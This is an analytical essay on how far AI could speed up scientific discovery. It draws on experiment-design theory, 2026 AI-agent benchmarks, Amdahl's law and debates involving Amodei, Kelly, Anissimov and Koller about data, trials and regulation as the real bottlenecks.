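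Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence. Claude solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator initialized with the time from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda (2026) confirmed this with a separate program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. For the P-256 curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate the generator produced.

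We can be sure of this answer without an experiment. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and each second could start a run of several thousand candidates, so there are a few hundred billion seeds to check. A seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 10⁴⁸ different values. A seed with some other origin would therefore have less than a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of matching a candidate by accident. Identifying the right candidate takes about 39 bits of each seed, which leaves some 120 bits to confirm it.

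The same kind of counting undermines the old suspicion that the NSA planted a weak curve. By Valsorda's estimate, an NSA free to choose the starting second and any of the first 16 suitable curves would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, while the method two cryptographers had described for planting a weak curve relied on 70. The generator also yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no convincing reason for the omissions. A bug in software from 1997 may have caused them, but the surviving records might not be enough to show that.

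Historical ciphers are a more modest example. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter that Napoleon had ordered sent to one of his generals in 1809. The model decoded it in six hours. Church told Live Science, in *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that the solution was "mechanically testable" because a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that also fitted the history.

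According to an AFP report, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Church thought AI mostly contributed persistence. Solving the letter without digital tools could have taken weeks, and historians had more important things to do, so it had sat in an online archive. The letter is therefore better evidence that people neglect data than that a superhuman reasoner could see far more in them. The same may be true of many other ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ones, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. He expected some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for them.

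The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how much coded text a codebreaker needs to find the key. If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are about 2⁸⁸ possible keys. English is so repetitive that each letter of a coded message supplies about 3.2 bits of information about the key, so about 28 letters are enough. With a much shorter message, several keys give sensible readings and nobody can tell which is right. The one-time pad is a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and never reused. Every message of that length is equally compatible with the coded text, so even unlimited intelligence would not help a reader work out which one was sent.

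The seeds and the letter could be recovered because a person had produced each of them by a definite procedure, and enough of the output survived to identify that procedure. Anyone who guesses the procedure can check the guess by repeating it and comparing the results. People had also already picked out the records that mattered. A commenter in an older LessWrong discussion, *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, complained that when researchers fed a machine exactly the observations it needed to rediscover a law of physics, they had done much of the discovering themselves. This complaint applies less to the seeds, because the hard part there was finding the right explanation, but somebody had still reduced the problem to a short list of numbers.

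Sometimes the answer survives in an object, but nobody has recorded it as data yet. Vesuvius carbonised the Herculaneum scrolls in 79 AD, and they are too fragile to unroll. AI is helping to read them, but only after researchers have X-rayed them. Nobody could have worked out from photographs of the outside that one scroll is a treatise on ethics.

Medical journals probably also contain neglected answers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described similar blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that cuts off circulation to the fingers. Hardly anyone had read both. Swanson proposed from the papers alone that fish oil might help these patients. An AI that had read every journal could make many such connections in a day. But the papers couldn't confirm that Swanson was right. Doctors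 had to give fish oil to patients and wait for the results, and in 1989 a small controlled trial found that it helped some of them.

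## The reply that experiments can be made fewer, faster and parallel

It took three years for Swanson's idea about fish oil to be tested in a small trial. Michael Anissimov, who had been media director of the Singularity Institute, thought a superintelligence could shorten most such delays. His *Think Twice*, written around 2012, is the fullest direct answer to Kelly. He agreed that science needs experiments but denied that they have to happen at the pace people are used to.

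### Inventions that came late

Anissimov began with inventions that people had all the parts for but failed to put together. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew in one until 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses 2,700 years ago, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the 1660s. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC, used some 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the sun, moon and planets. According to Anissimov, nobody built anything as complex for another 1,400 years.

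He also cited an Indian medical text from around the eighth century AD that, by his account, describes inoculation against smallpox. That is about a thousand years before Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1796. He put the gap at more than two thousand years, apparently because he misdated the text to 750 BC.

These cases make it plausible that a cleverer person would have come up with the ideas sooner. They are weaker evidence about experiments, because most of the ideas are easy to test. Anyone who thinks of a balloon can find out in an afternoon whether it flies. Vaccination is the closest to Kelly's examples, since Jenner had to wait about seven weeks between giving a boy cowpox and exposing him to smallpox.

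### Four ways to speed up experiments

Anissimov's main argument was that an AI could run each experiment faster, learn more from each one, run many at once and choose the most useful ones. As an example of running many at once, he cited a robotic system that was already testing 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each and measuring how the response changed with the dose. He imagined warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments simultaneously. Running experiments in parallel is his most convincing proposal because it needs only money and engineering, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any single result.

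Anissimov suggested making experiments faster by making them smaller. An experimenter could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall the height of the tower, whereas a grain falls one millimetre in about 0.014 seconds. This experiment is faster because the fall is shorter, but shrinking an experiment doesn't speed up every process. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, whatever the size of the dish.

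For cells, he proposed building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. Kelly's point about simulations applies here too, and Anissimov accepted that someone would have to check such models against reality. He thought an AI could then run the checked parts millions of times faster than the real thing, so its calendar "might be measured in microseconds rather than months". This estimate leaves out the time the checking takes. His argument was stronger when he questioned how much there was to check. Kelly had assumed that curing ageing requires a thorough understanding of cells, but doctors might only need to repair damage faster than it builds up.

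Anissimov also pointed to the Second World War, which he said produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. He guessed that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war because of more money, more scientists and harder work. An AI could get a similar speedup by running thousands of copies of itself. British radar and the first jet flight both came before the war, so the example is somewhat generous. Still, the first nuclear test came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, which shows that money and people can speed up a project a lot when most of the delay lies in building things.

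Experiments in particle physics are harder to speed up. One reader of Anissimov's post called the Large Hadron Collider the best current example of a project where intelligence helps least, because accelerators have had no equivalent of Moore's law. The collider already runs its experiments in parallel, with up to a billion collisions a second. Running more at once would hardly have shortened the wait for the Higgs particle, because most of that time was spent getting the collider built.

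Anissimov's remaining proposal was to choose experiments better. He thought a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments to reach an insight that would take a lesser one a thousand. He gave no example, but researchers have worked out how far the number of experiments can fall in a large class of problems, those that involve finding out what causes what.

### What observation cannot settle about causes

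Suppose biologists find that two genes, A and B, tend to be active together, and want to know whether A drives B or B drives A. They measure each gene's activity on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and find a correlation of 0.8. If A drives B, then B equals 0.8 times A plus random noise. If B drives A, then A equals 0.8 times B plus random noise. When both the driving gene's activity and the noise follow a bell curve, the two arrangements produce the same scatter of points, so even a million more measurements would not help the biologists choose between them. An experiment would help, because forcing A up to 3 would raise B's average to 2.4 if A drives B, but leave it at 0 if B drives A.

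Observation does settle some cases. Rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, and knowing whether it rained normally doesn't help us guess whether the sprinkler ran. But once we know that the lawn is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes it more likely that the sprinkler ran. This pattern shows that rain and the sprinkler both cause the wet lawn. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gives the general rule that observation can distinguish two causal diagrams only if they differ in which variables are directly linked or in which unlinked pairs share a common effect. A chain from A to B to C therefore looks the same as a chain from C to B to A, or as B causing both A and C.

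Extra assumptions can help too. Liu, Peng and colleagues (*Causal Discovery Bench*, 2026) note that in a simple linear system whose noise does not follow a bell curve, statisticians can recover the directions of cause and effect from observations alone. So a very good reader could learn more about causes from old data than most scientists do, if the assumptions are true.

### Changing many things at once

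Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, showed that finding every causal link among N variables may take N − 1 experiments if the investigator changes one variable at a time. If the investigator can randomise any number of variables at once, it takes at most log₂(N) + 1. For 1,024 variables, this reduces the number of experiments from as many as 1,023 to at most 11.

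So few experiments are enough because each variable can be given its own ten-digit binary number, from 0 to 1,023. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on through the tenth. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. If the one left alone responds, after allowing for all the others, the randomised one directly causes it. If it doesn't respond, either the two have no direct link or the influence runs the other way. The eleventh experiment, in which the investigator only observes, shows whether there is a link. If the equipment can change only 16 variables at a time, the total rises to 191.

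This result strongly supports Anissimov, since good design cuts the number of experiments by a factor of 93. But the design saves time only when the laboratory cannot run every experiment at once, as is usually the case. The investigator can choose all 11 sets of variables in advance and test them side by side on separate groups of cells, but the 1,023 single-variable experiments can run side by side too. In a laboratory with unlimited space, both plans would take one round, so the better design would cost less but be no faster.

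Living things also violate the proof's assumptions. It assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that there is no feedback, and that the data show every dependence without error. But the body has feedback. For example, a rise in blood sugar raises insulin, which lowers blood sugar. Biologists also never measure everything that matters, and patients may differ in what causes what, which creates the same difficulty as a hidden cause. Eberhardt and his co-authors conjectured that hidden causes would only raise the number of experiments required to 2 log₂(N), or 20 for 1,024 variables.

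The practical obstacles may be worse. Eberhardt and colleagues mentioned studies that suppress several genes at once, but pointed out that suppressing a gene isn't the same as randomising it. A cell with half its genes randomised would probably die. Experimenters also can't randomise some variables, such as a person's age.

### Trading tests for weeks

A simpler problem shows how the number of tests trades off against time. Pharmacologists have 1,024 doses of a drug and want the lowest one that works. They know that the highest dose works and that every dose above a working one also works. Each test takes a week. They can test a dose in the middle, discard half the range and repeat, which takes ten tests over ten weeks. Or they can test the 1,023 lower doses at once and have the answer in one week.

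Intermediate schedules are also possible. With *k* tests a week, each week's results divide the remaining range into *k* + 1 parts, so *r* weeks are enough if (*k* + 1)<sup>*r*</sup> is at least 1,024.

| Weeks | Tests each week | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Cutting the time from ten weeks to two requires only 52 extra tests, but cutting it to one requires another 961. Getting an answer takes at least a week, however many tests are run. Faster thinking would save almost no time, because choosing the next dose takes moments.

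The pharmacologists can test every dose at once only because they can list the doses before they start. Chemists who redesign a molecule according to how the last version failed can't list the versions in advance. They could prepare for every possible result, but ten yes-or-no tests in a row would mean preparing 1,023 possible experiments, and real experiments have more than two outcomes. Anissimov imagined an AI testing millions of hypotheses simultaneously in one small building. That would cover many possibilities, and a more intelligent AI would think of better ones, but a result that nobody had planned for would still require another round of experiments.

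### How well AI agents choose experiments

Anissimov could only guess how well a machine would choose experiments, but by 2026 researchers could measure it. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) gave AI agents the standard laboratory problem of heating one face of a plate and working out from its temperatures how well the material conducts heat, how much it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. The plate was a detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the right answers. Each agent received the results of one experiment and could design four more. To interpret the results, it had a simpler simulator, which in many tasks left out something important, such as a glued joint inside the plate. For each property, the agent had to give a range that it was 95 percent sure contained the true value.

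When the simulator was missing some physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94 percent. For the other seven models at their default settings, the figure was between 20 and 62 percent. Much of the difference came from the choice of experiments. In some plates, conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant. Heating such a plate strongly gives its conductivity when hot, but the task was to find the value at room temperature. Astra ran a gently heated experiment in 70 percent of the tasks with missing physics, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 8 percent. In one example, the true value was 0.70. Astra's estimate was 0.70, while Opus's was 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75.

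Opus had enough data to do better. Extending the trend in its own two results would have given 0.71. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus's ranges contained the true value 93 percent of the time, though it still heated gently in only 18 percent of runs. It improved mainly by working out which of its data to trust. This supports the case for thinking, because Opus was still limited to four new experiments, though it had to write about 20 times as much.

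Jack Clark, in *Import AI 482*, took the results as a sign that the most powerful models are becoming careful in the way real scientists are. This seems a fair reading, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Fable. But Weston and colleagues say an expert would heat briefly and gently anyway. They did not test human experts, so the benchmark shows that two models can follow good practice without being told to, but not whether they choose better than people.

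Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on a problem much like the one Eberhardt and his co-authors had analysed. Agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome by choosing observations and experiments within a fixed budget. In the linear version, 94.4 percent of the errors the researchers could trace came from poor experimental design rather than misreading the results. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 well-controlled data, it found the exact set of causes in 14 of 15 cases. But it ran no controlled experiments of its own, even when they showed it the causal diagram and asked only how strong each effect was.

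A budget 125 times larger partly made up for this, raising the share of exactly right answers from 17 to 78 percent. But agents with four basic statistical tools did even better on the original budget, because they got more out of cheap observations. This worked because the agents could observe every relevant variable, which biologists can rarely do. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being prompted to, found exactly the right causes every time on one set of problems.

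Slightly older models were much worse at this. Deb and colleagues found that a simple, well-established algorithm made better use of experiments than GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, and that Sonnet scored higher when it could only observe. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their experiments than when they were given random ones, but choosing made little difference for the open models. Agents can also be too thrifty. In *SLDBench v2* (2026), agents picked experiments from a priced catalogue. They favoured cheap ones and sometimes left whole combinations of settings untested.

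*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) provides evidence closer to real laboratories. Five of its tasks are built from published measurements, and a sixth from a model of a published experiment. In one task, the agent chose 96 variants of a DNA-cutting enzyme in each of four rounds, seeing the results of each round before planning the next. In every task, the agent could measure at most 11 percent of the candidates. To pass, it had to find enough good candidates and also rank ones it had never measured. Only 51 of 180 attempts passed, but GPT-6 Astra passed 72 percent of its attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 67 percent.

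By the second round, even the agents that failed were picking good candidates 2 to 7.6 times as often as random selection would, and for the successful agents the figure was 3 to 10 times in most tasks. That is a large saving for a laboratory, though far short of the hundredfold one Anissimov imagined. A competent chemist would also beat random selection.

Good choices can also save rounds of experiments. In a biosensor task, about 70 percent of the successful agents' first-round picks were good, a rate that the unsuccessful agents reached only in the third and last round. If each round took a month, reaching that rate two rounds earlier would save two months. The agents in this task got their results immediately because laboratories had already made the measurements.

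## The view that intelligence speeds science up until something else limits it

Choosing experiments better speeds up research only while poor choices are slowing it down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, based a forecast on this kind of limit in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that a superhuman AI would not transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and experimenting on living things take time. But he found it equally implausible that such an AI would add very little. He guessed that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

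The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast start when powerful AI exists. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students. Kelly's complaint about an AI that only thinks therefore doesn't apply to this forecast.

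### What limits a very capable AI

Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output that comes from adding a little more of one resource while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He listed five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI:

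- **The speed of the outside world.** This covers Kelly's calendar time and the need to do many experiments in sequence. Amodei thought a cancer cure might have a minimum development time that no amount of intelligence could reduce.
- **Need for data.** Like Kelly, he used particle physics as his example, and he thought a superintelligence might help there mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
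- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law to get results.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

With this list, Amodei accepted most of Kelly's premises. But unlike Kelly, he expected intelligence to find ways around most of the limits over time, except for physical laws. For instance, it might develop laboratory-dish methods that replace animal experiments. He also thought that an AI improving itself would affect science less than people imagine, because each further gain in intelligence would run into the same obstacles.

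### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, who once worked in biology, claimed that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as new microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. He guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

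One of his reasons was that the same few researchers often make several big discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries come from skill more than from long searches. That is some evidence, but a researcher who has made one big discovery also gets more money and better students for the next. He also noted that many of the successful projects were small and unfashionable, so money alone can't explain them.

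His other main reason was that scientists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. He wrote that biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, and took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This overstates the delay, because the biologists who first saw the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987 did not know what they were for. In 2005 three groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 an experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed that it protected the bacteria from viruses. Gene editing followed about five years later. Still, the decisive step in 2005 came from comparing sequences in databases, which an AI could have done in minutes once biologists had sequenced enough viruses.

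Suppose Amodei is right that these discoveries would come ten times as fast. If they account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its present pace, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years, which is within his range, but a hundred would take about eighteen. Fitting a century of progress into a decade depends on his further claim that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries.

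Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, even though both are accelerations of at least a hundredfold. He held both views because he believed that discoveries involve a fixed delay. If a discovery needs five rounds of year-long experiments, nobody can make it within a year, but thousands of teams could each make one after five years.

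This works only if the discoveries don't depend on each other. Amodei thought many of them, perhaps most, were independent, but some of his examples form a chain. Biologists couldn't have developed CRISPR without DNA sequencing, and they couldn't have sequenced DNA without learning what it was made of. A thousand years of progress would presumably contain much longer chains, so this part of the forecast is hard to believe.

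### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Suppose an AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, that share now takes *p*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *p*, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

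However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman used the law to criticise forecasts like Amodei's. He supposed that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project. If AI does this part 100 times faster, the project takes 0.95 + 0.0005 = 0.9505 times as long, a saving of just under 5 percent. A four-year project would finish about ten weeks early. Blekhman thinks biologists lose far more time to breeding mice, recruiting patients and waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant.

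The calculation is right, but it applies to an AI that only reads and suggests. Amodei expected AI to direct nearly everything biologists do, which makes *p* much larger. His forecast is still demanding, because a tenfold speed-up requires 1/(1 − *p*) to be at least 10, so at most a tenth of the project's present duration can be impossible to shorten. A ten-year project that includes a two-year wait for mice to age can never run more than five times as fast unless someone finds a way to avoid the wait.

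In practice the requirement is stricter, because nothing becomes instantaneous. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated that future AI might speed up intellectual tasks by as much as 100 times and laboratory work by as much as 25. At those speeds, a project that is now 30 percent thinking, 60 percent laboratory work and 10 percent unavoidable waiting would take 0.003 + 0.024 + 0.1 = 0.127 of its former time, a speed-up of about 8 times. If the waiting were 30 percent and the laboratory work 40, the speed-up would be only about 3 times.

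Even these figures may be too generous. The estimate for laboratory work rests partly on evidence about how many experiments a machine completes rather than how long each one takes. One automated system ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, partly by handling 16 samples at once. The eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted were sceptical that AI would greatly speed up the design or execution of experiments, but found a large speedup more plausible for writing and publishing papers.

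The law also shows how the marginal returns to intelligence fall. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a project, making that part 10 times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster. Making that part 100 times faster raises the overall speedup to 9.2 times, and making it 1,000 times faster raises it to only 9.9. By then, a smarter AI helps very little unless it can shorten the remaining tenth.

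People who use the law disagree about what that remaining part contains. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why Amodei estimated 5 to 10 years and not 5 to 10 months. In Liang's model, the part that AI can't speed up is human judgement about decisions too new for the AI to predict, and physical delays add to this. If AIs learn to make those judgements, only the physical delays remain, such as the wait for the mice.

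Liang also mentioned computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people with more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. This fits Amodei's argument about parallel work. A biologist who must wait two years for every result could still use AI to study a hundred diseases in that time instead of one.

### When AI changes the list of tasks

To use Amdahl's law, a forecaster has to list the tasks in a project and estimate how much faster each could go. Hebenstreit and colleagues considered only the methods biologists use now, because they thought it too hard to predict which experiments AI might replace. That makes their estimates easier to check, but it leaves out new methods, which are one of the main ways science speeds up.

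A better idea can remove a slow step altogether, as happened with pregnancy tests. In the 1930s, a laboratory would inject a woman's urine into young mice and examine their ovaries about four days later. Nobody could make the ovaries respond much sooner, so under the law most of those days would have counted as impossible to shorten. In 1960 researchers introduced a test that used antibodies to detect the pregnancy hormone directly, which took a couple of hours and needed no mice.

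Bad ideas can add slow steps, too. In the 2000s and 2010s, several drug companies tried to prevent heart attacks with drugs that raise HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, by blocking a protein called CETP. Pfizer stopped its large trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. Roche stopped one in 2012 and Eli Lilly another in 2015 because their drugs weren't helping. Merck found in 2017 that its drug worked slightly, probably by lowering other kinds of cholesterol, but decided not to seek approval. A better target would have helped these companies much more than faster laboratories.

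But it isn't clear that more intelligence alone would have saved them. In 2012 geneticists reported that people born with a gene variant that raises HDL had as many heart attacks as everyone else. This finding, based on genetic data from more than 100,000 people, was strong evidence against the theory behind the drugs. Nobody had collected data on that scale when Pfizer began its programme. A very capable AI might have doubted the theory or asked for the genetic study earlier, but it would still have needed someone to collect the data before it could know the result.

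The potential saving is large because most drugs fail. According to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese review of AI in medicine, about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never win approval, and 40 to 50 percent of the failures happen because the drug doesn't work well enough. Suppose a field tests one candidate at a time, spending four years on each failure and eight on a success. At a success rate of one in ten, there would be nine failures on average before the first success, for an average wait of 44 years. If AI raised the rate to one in two, the average wait would fall to 12 years without any trial becoming shorter.

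Testing candidates side by side would reduce this advantage. If ten candidates each have a one in ten chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will succeed within eight years. Good judgement therefore saves the most time when trials are too expensive to run many at once, or when everyone in a field is pursuing the same wrong theory.

Amdahl's law can also overestimate the speedup, because it assumes that tasks AI doesn't speed up will take no longer than before. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that AI could propose experiments far faster than researchers can carry them out. If a laboratory can run 50 experiments a year and receives 5,000 plausible proposals, it will never run most of them. Unless the AI can also tell which 50 are worth running, the extra proposals may just give the researchers more to sort through.

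### Amodei's position in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if progress continued for another year or two. He had become more worried about regulation. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and he predicted that large numbers of AI-designed drugs would overload it. He hoped that drugs with larger effects would need smaller trials, and that AI simulations would soon replace some of the slow steps, such as toxicity tests in several animal species.

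Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, is less hopeful about the trials. According to Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*, she argues that improving the odds that a drug works does not speed up proving that it works. Larger effects allow smaller trials, which are quicker to fill. But measuring how many patients remain free of cancer after five years takes five years, however good the drug is.

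On 15 August Amodei responded on X to complaints that AI leaders had turned the public against AI by talking too much about its dangers. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced most of the post on his blog (2026). Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people thought it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, but he did not withdraw the forecast and hoped for "early glimmers" within months. Ana Maria Constantin noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026) that Anthropic was then weeks from an expected stock market listing.

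By November he was making the promise again, more boldly. In a video for investors, quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin 2026), he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. In his more careful 2024 essay, he expected AI to eliminate most cancer but thought some rare and difficult kinds might persist, and he warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He also wrote in 2024 that AI companies can come off like propagandists when they talk about all the amazing benefits of AI. The video was meant to sell shares, so it is weaker evidence of what he believes than the essay, which sets out its assumptions.

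Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called the ten-year timetable impossible. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026) that Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, found the vision appealing but unlikely, because biologists still have large gaps in their knowledge and reliable evidence has to come from randomised trials in people. Ricks expected steady, gradual progress.

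Amodei could answer that he expects AI to close the gaps in biology, but the trials are a bigger problem for his timetable. If approval still takes seven or eight years, a drug would have to enter the process by late 2028 or 2029 to reach patients before the decade ends in November 2036. That would leave AI two or three years to find treatments for four of the most studied groups of diseases in medicine. If reforms and better drugs cut the process to two years, AI would have until 2034.

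## The view that measurement, regulation and money are the limits

How far anyone could shorten that process depends on what takes up the time. Kelly thought it was mostly waiting for living tissue, which grows, sickens and heals at its own pace. In 2026 several people who develop drugs or write about them agreed with Kelly that intelligence is not the main shortage, but they pointed to shortages of data, instruments, money and permission. The difference matters because people created some of these shortages and could relieve them. A parliament could, for example, vote to have drug applications reviewed faster.

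### Biology that nobody has measured

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who runs the AI drug-discovery company insitro, published an essay called "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands" in August 2026. The magic wand in the title stands for the hope that a clever enough AI will find cures hidden in what people already know. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, reports that Koller thinks this hope assumes we already understand human biology well enough, and that her answer is "We don't." She expects AI to transform health eventually, but she thinks biology has too many special cases for a superintelligence to reason it all out, so people have to measure it.

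This is close to Kelly's first premise, and Koller has more evidence for it than he gave. She divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on that mechanism, and getting the drug to the right patients. AI has made its most visible progress in making the drug. Koller complains that this produces better drugs for the wrong mechanisms, which insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* describes as building "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

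Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to the essay, cites a study of 640 drugs in late-stage trials, in which lack of effect caused 57 percent of the failures and safety problems caused 17 percent. Companies also concentrate on familiar targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. In 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairings involved just 37 targets.

A drug can also fail with the right target, for example because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue. But drugs whose targets have support from human genetics succeed about 2.6 times as often as others, which suggests that knowing the cause of a disease matters a great deal. The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that successfully completed late-stage trials rose from 4 to 19 percent after the company began demanding better evidence about targets, doses and patients. This partly supports the case for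 intelligence, since the company was choosing its projects better, but it needed measurements to do so.

Some researchers hope to avoid much of this work with a virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a disturbance. Koller objects that biologists have recorded too few disturbances. Humans have about 19,400 genes that code for proteins and at least several hundred types of cell. Switching off each gene in each type would take roughly 10 million experiments, and switching off every pair of genes would take 10 billion or more. Deep Phenotype puts the shortfall for single genes at about a thousandfold.

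That estimate looks too pessimistic. The largest such screen listed in the companion, by Xaira Therapeutics, covered the genome in 16 kinds of cell. If it tested nearly every gene in each kind, it supplied about 300,000 of the 10 million experiments, or about a thirtieth. The equivalent screen in 2022 used two kinds of cell. If coverage kept growing eightfold every four years, it would reach 500 kinds in about seven more years. But testing pairs of genes would still be far out of reach, as would testing most combinations of dose, timing and disease.

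Automated laboratories could do many of these experiments, but Koller's argument also concerns what they would measure. Most diseases involve many types of cell affecting each other over time, and studying that often takes a living organism. Animals are not always a good substitute for patients. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30 percent of the protein changes found in patients. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, warns that feeding AI data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster.

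Koller also points out that programmers find out quickly whether their code works, whereas drug developers may wait years to learn whether a patient benefited. This is an example of Kelly's calendar time, and insitro estimates that AI could realistically shorten the time between choosing a drug candidate and launching it by only 11 to 17 percent. But Koller thinks a better understanding of disease could provide earlier signs that a drug is working. She doesn't think biologists have to map everything first: "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines."

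Money is an obstacle here. Shaywitz explains that a company can patent a molecule it invents and keep most of the profit, but an early sign of benefit that every company can use also helps its competitors. Scannell argues that such a measurement could be worth a great deal to patients without repaying whoever developed it. Governments and disease charities could relieve this shortage without any new intelligence by paying for the work instead.

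Koller's diagnosis suits her business, because insitro sells the kind of disease understanding that she says is missing. The company has worked with Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly and Gilead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led a $143 million investment in insitro in 2020, ran the essay in its newsletter, according to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026). Shaywitz once tried to persuade his employer's investment team to back insitro. The failure rates come from other people's published research, but the thousandfold gap and the 11 to 17 percent are insitro's own estimates and deserve more caution.

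Aviv Regev, who leads early research at the drug company Genentech and so has her own stake in the answer, is more hopeful. She said in an interview (Nuwer 2026, *Aviv Regev*) that biologists can now run experiments that gather very large, rich datasets, and that AI can help them fill the gaps and decide what to measure next. She and Koller could both be right, because biologists may not yet have gathered the data they are now able to gather.

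### Instruments that do not exist

More measurements of the same kind may not be enough. Alex Plesa, who studies ageing at Harvard's Wyss Institute, argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026) that a tool for studying cells can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many things at once, but can't do all three. Plesa gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. A biologist can make three or four of its proteins glow and watch them in real time, but measuring the activity of thousands of genes means breaking the cell open and waiting several days for the results.

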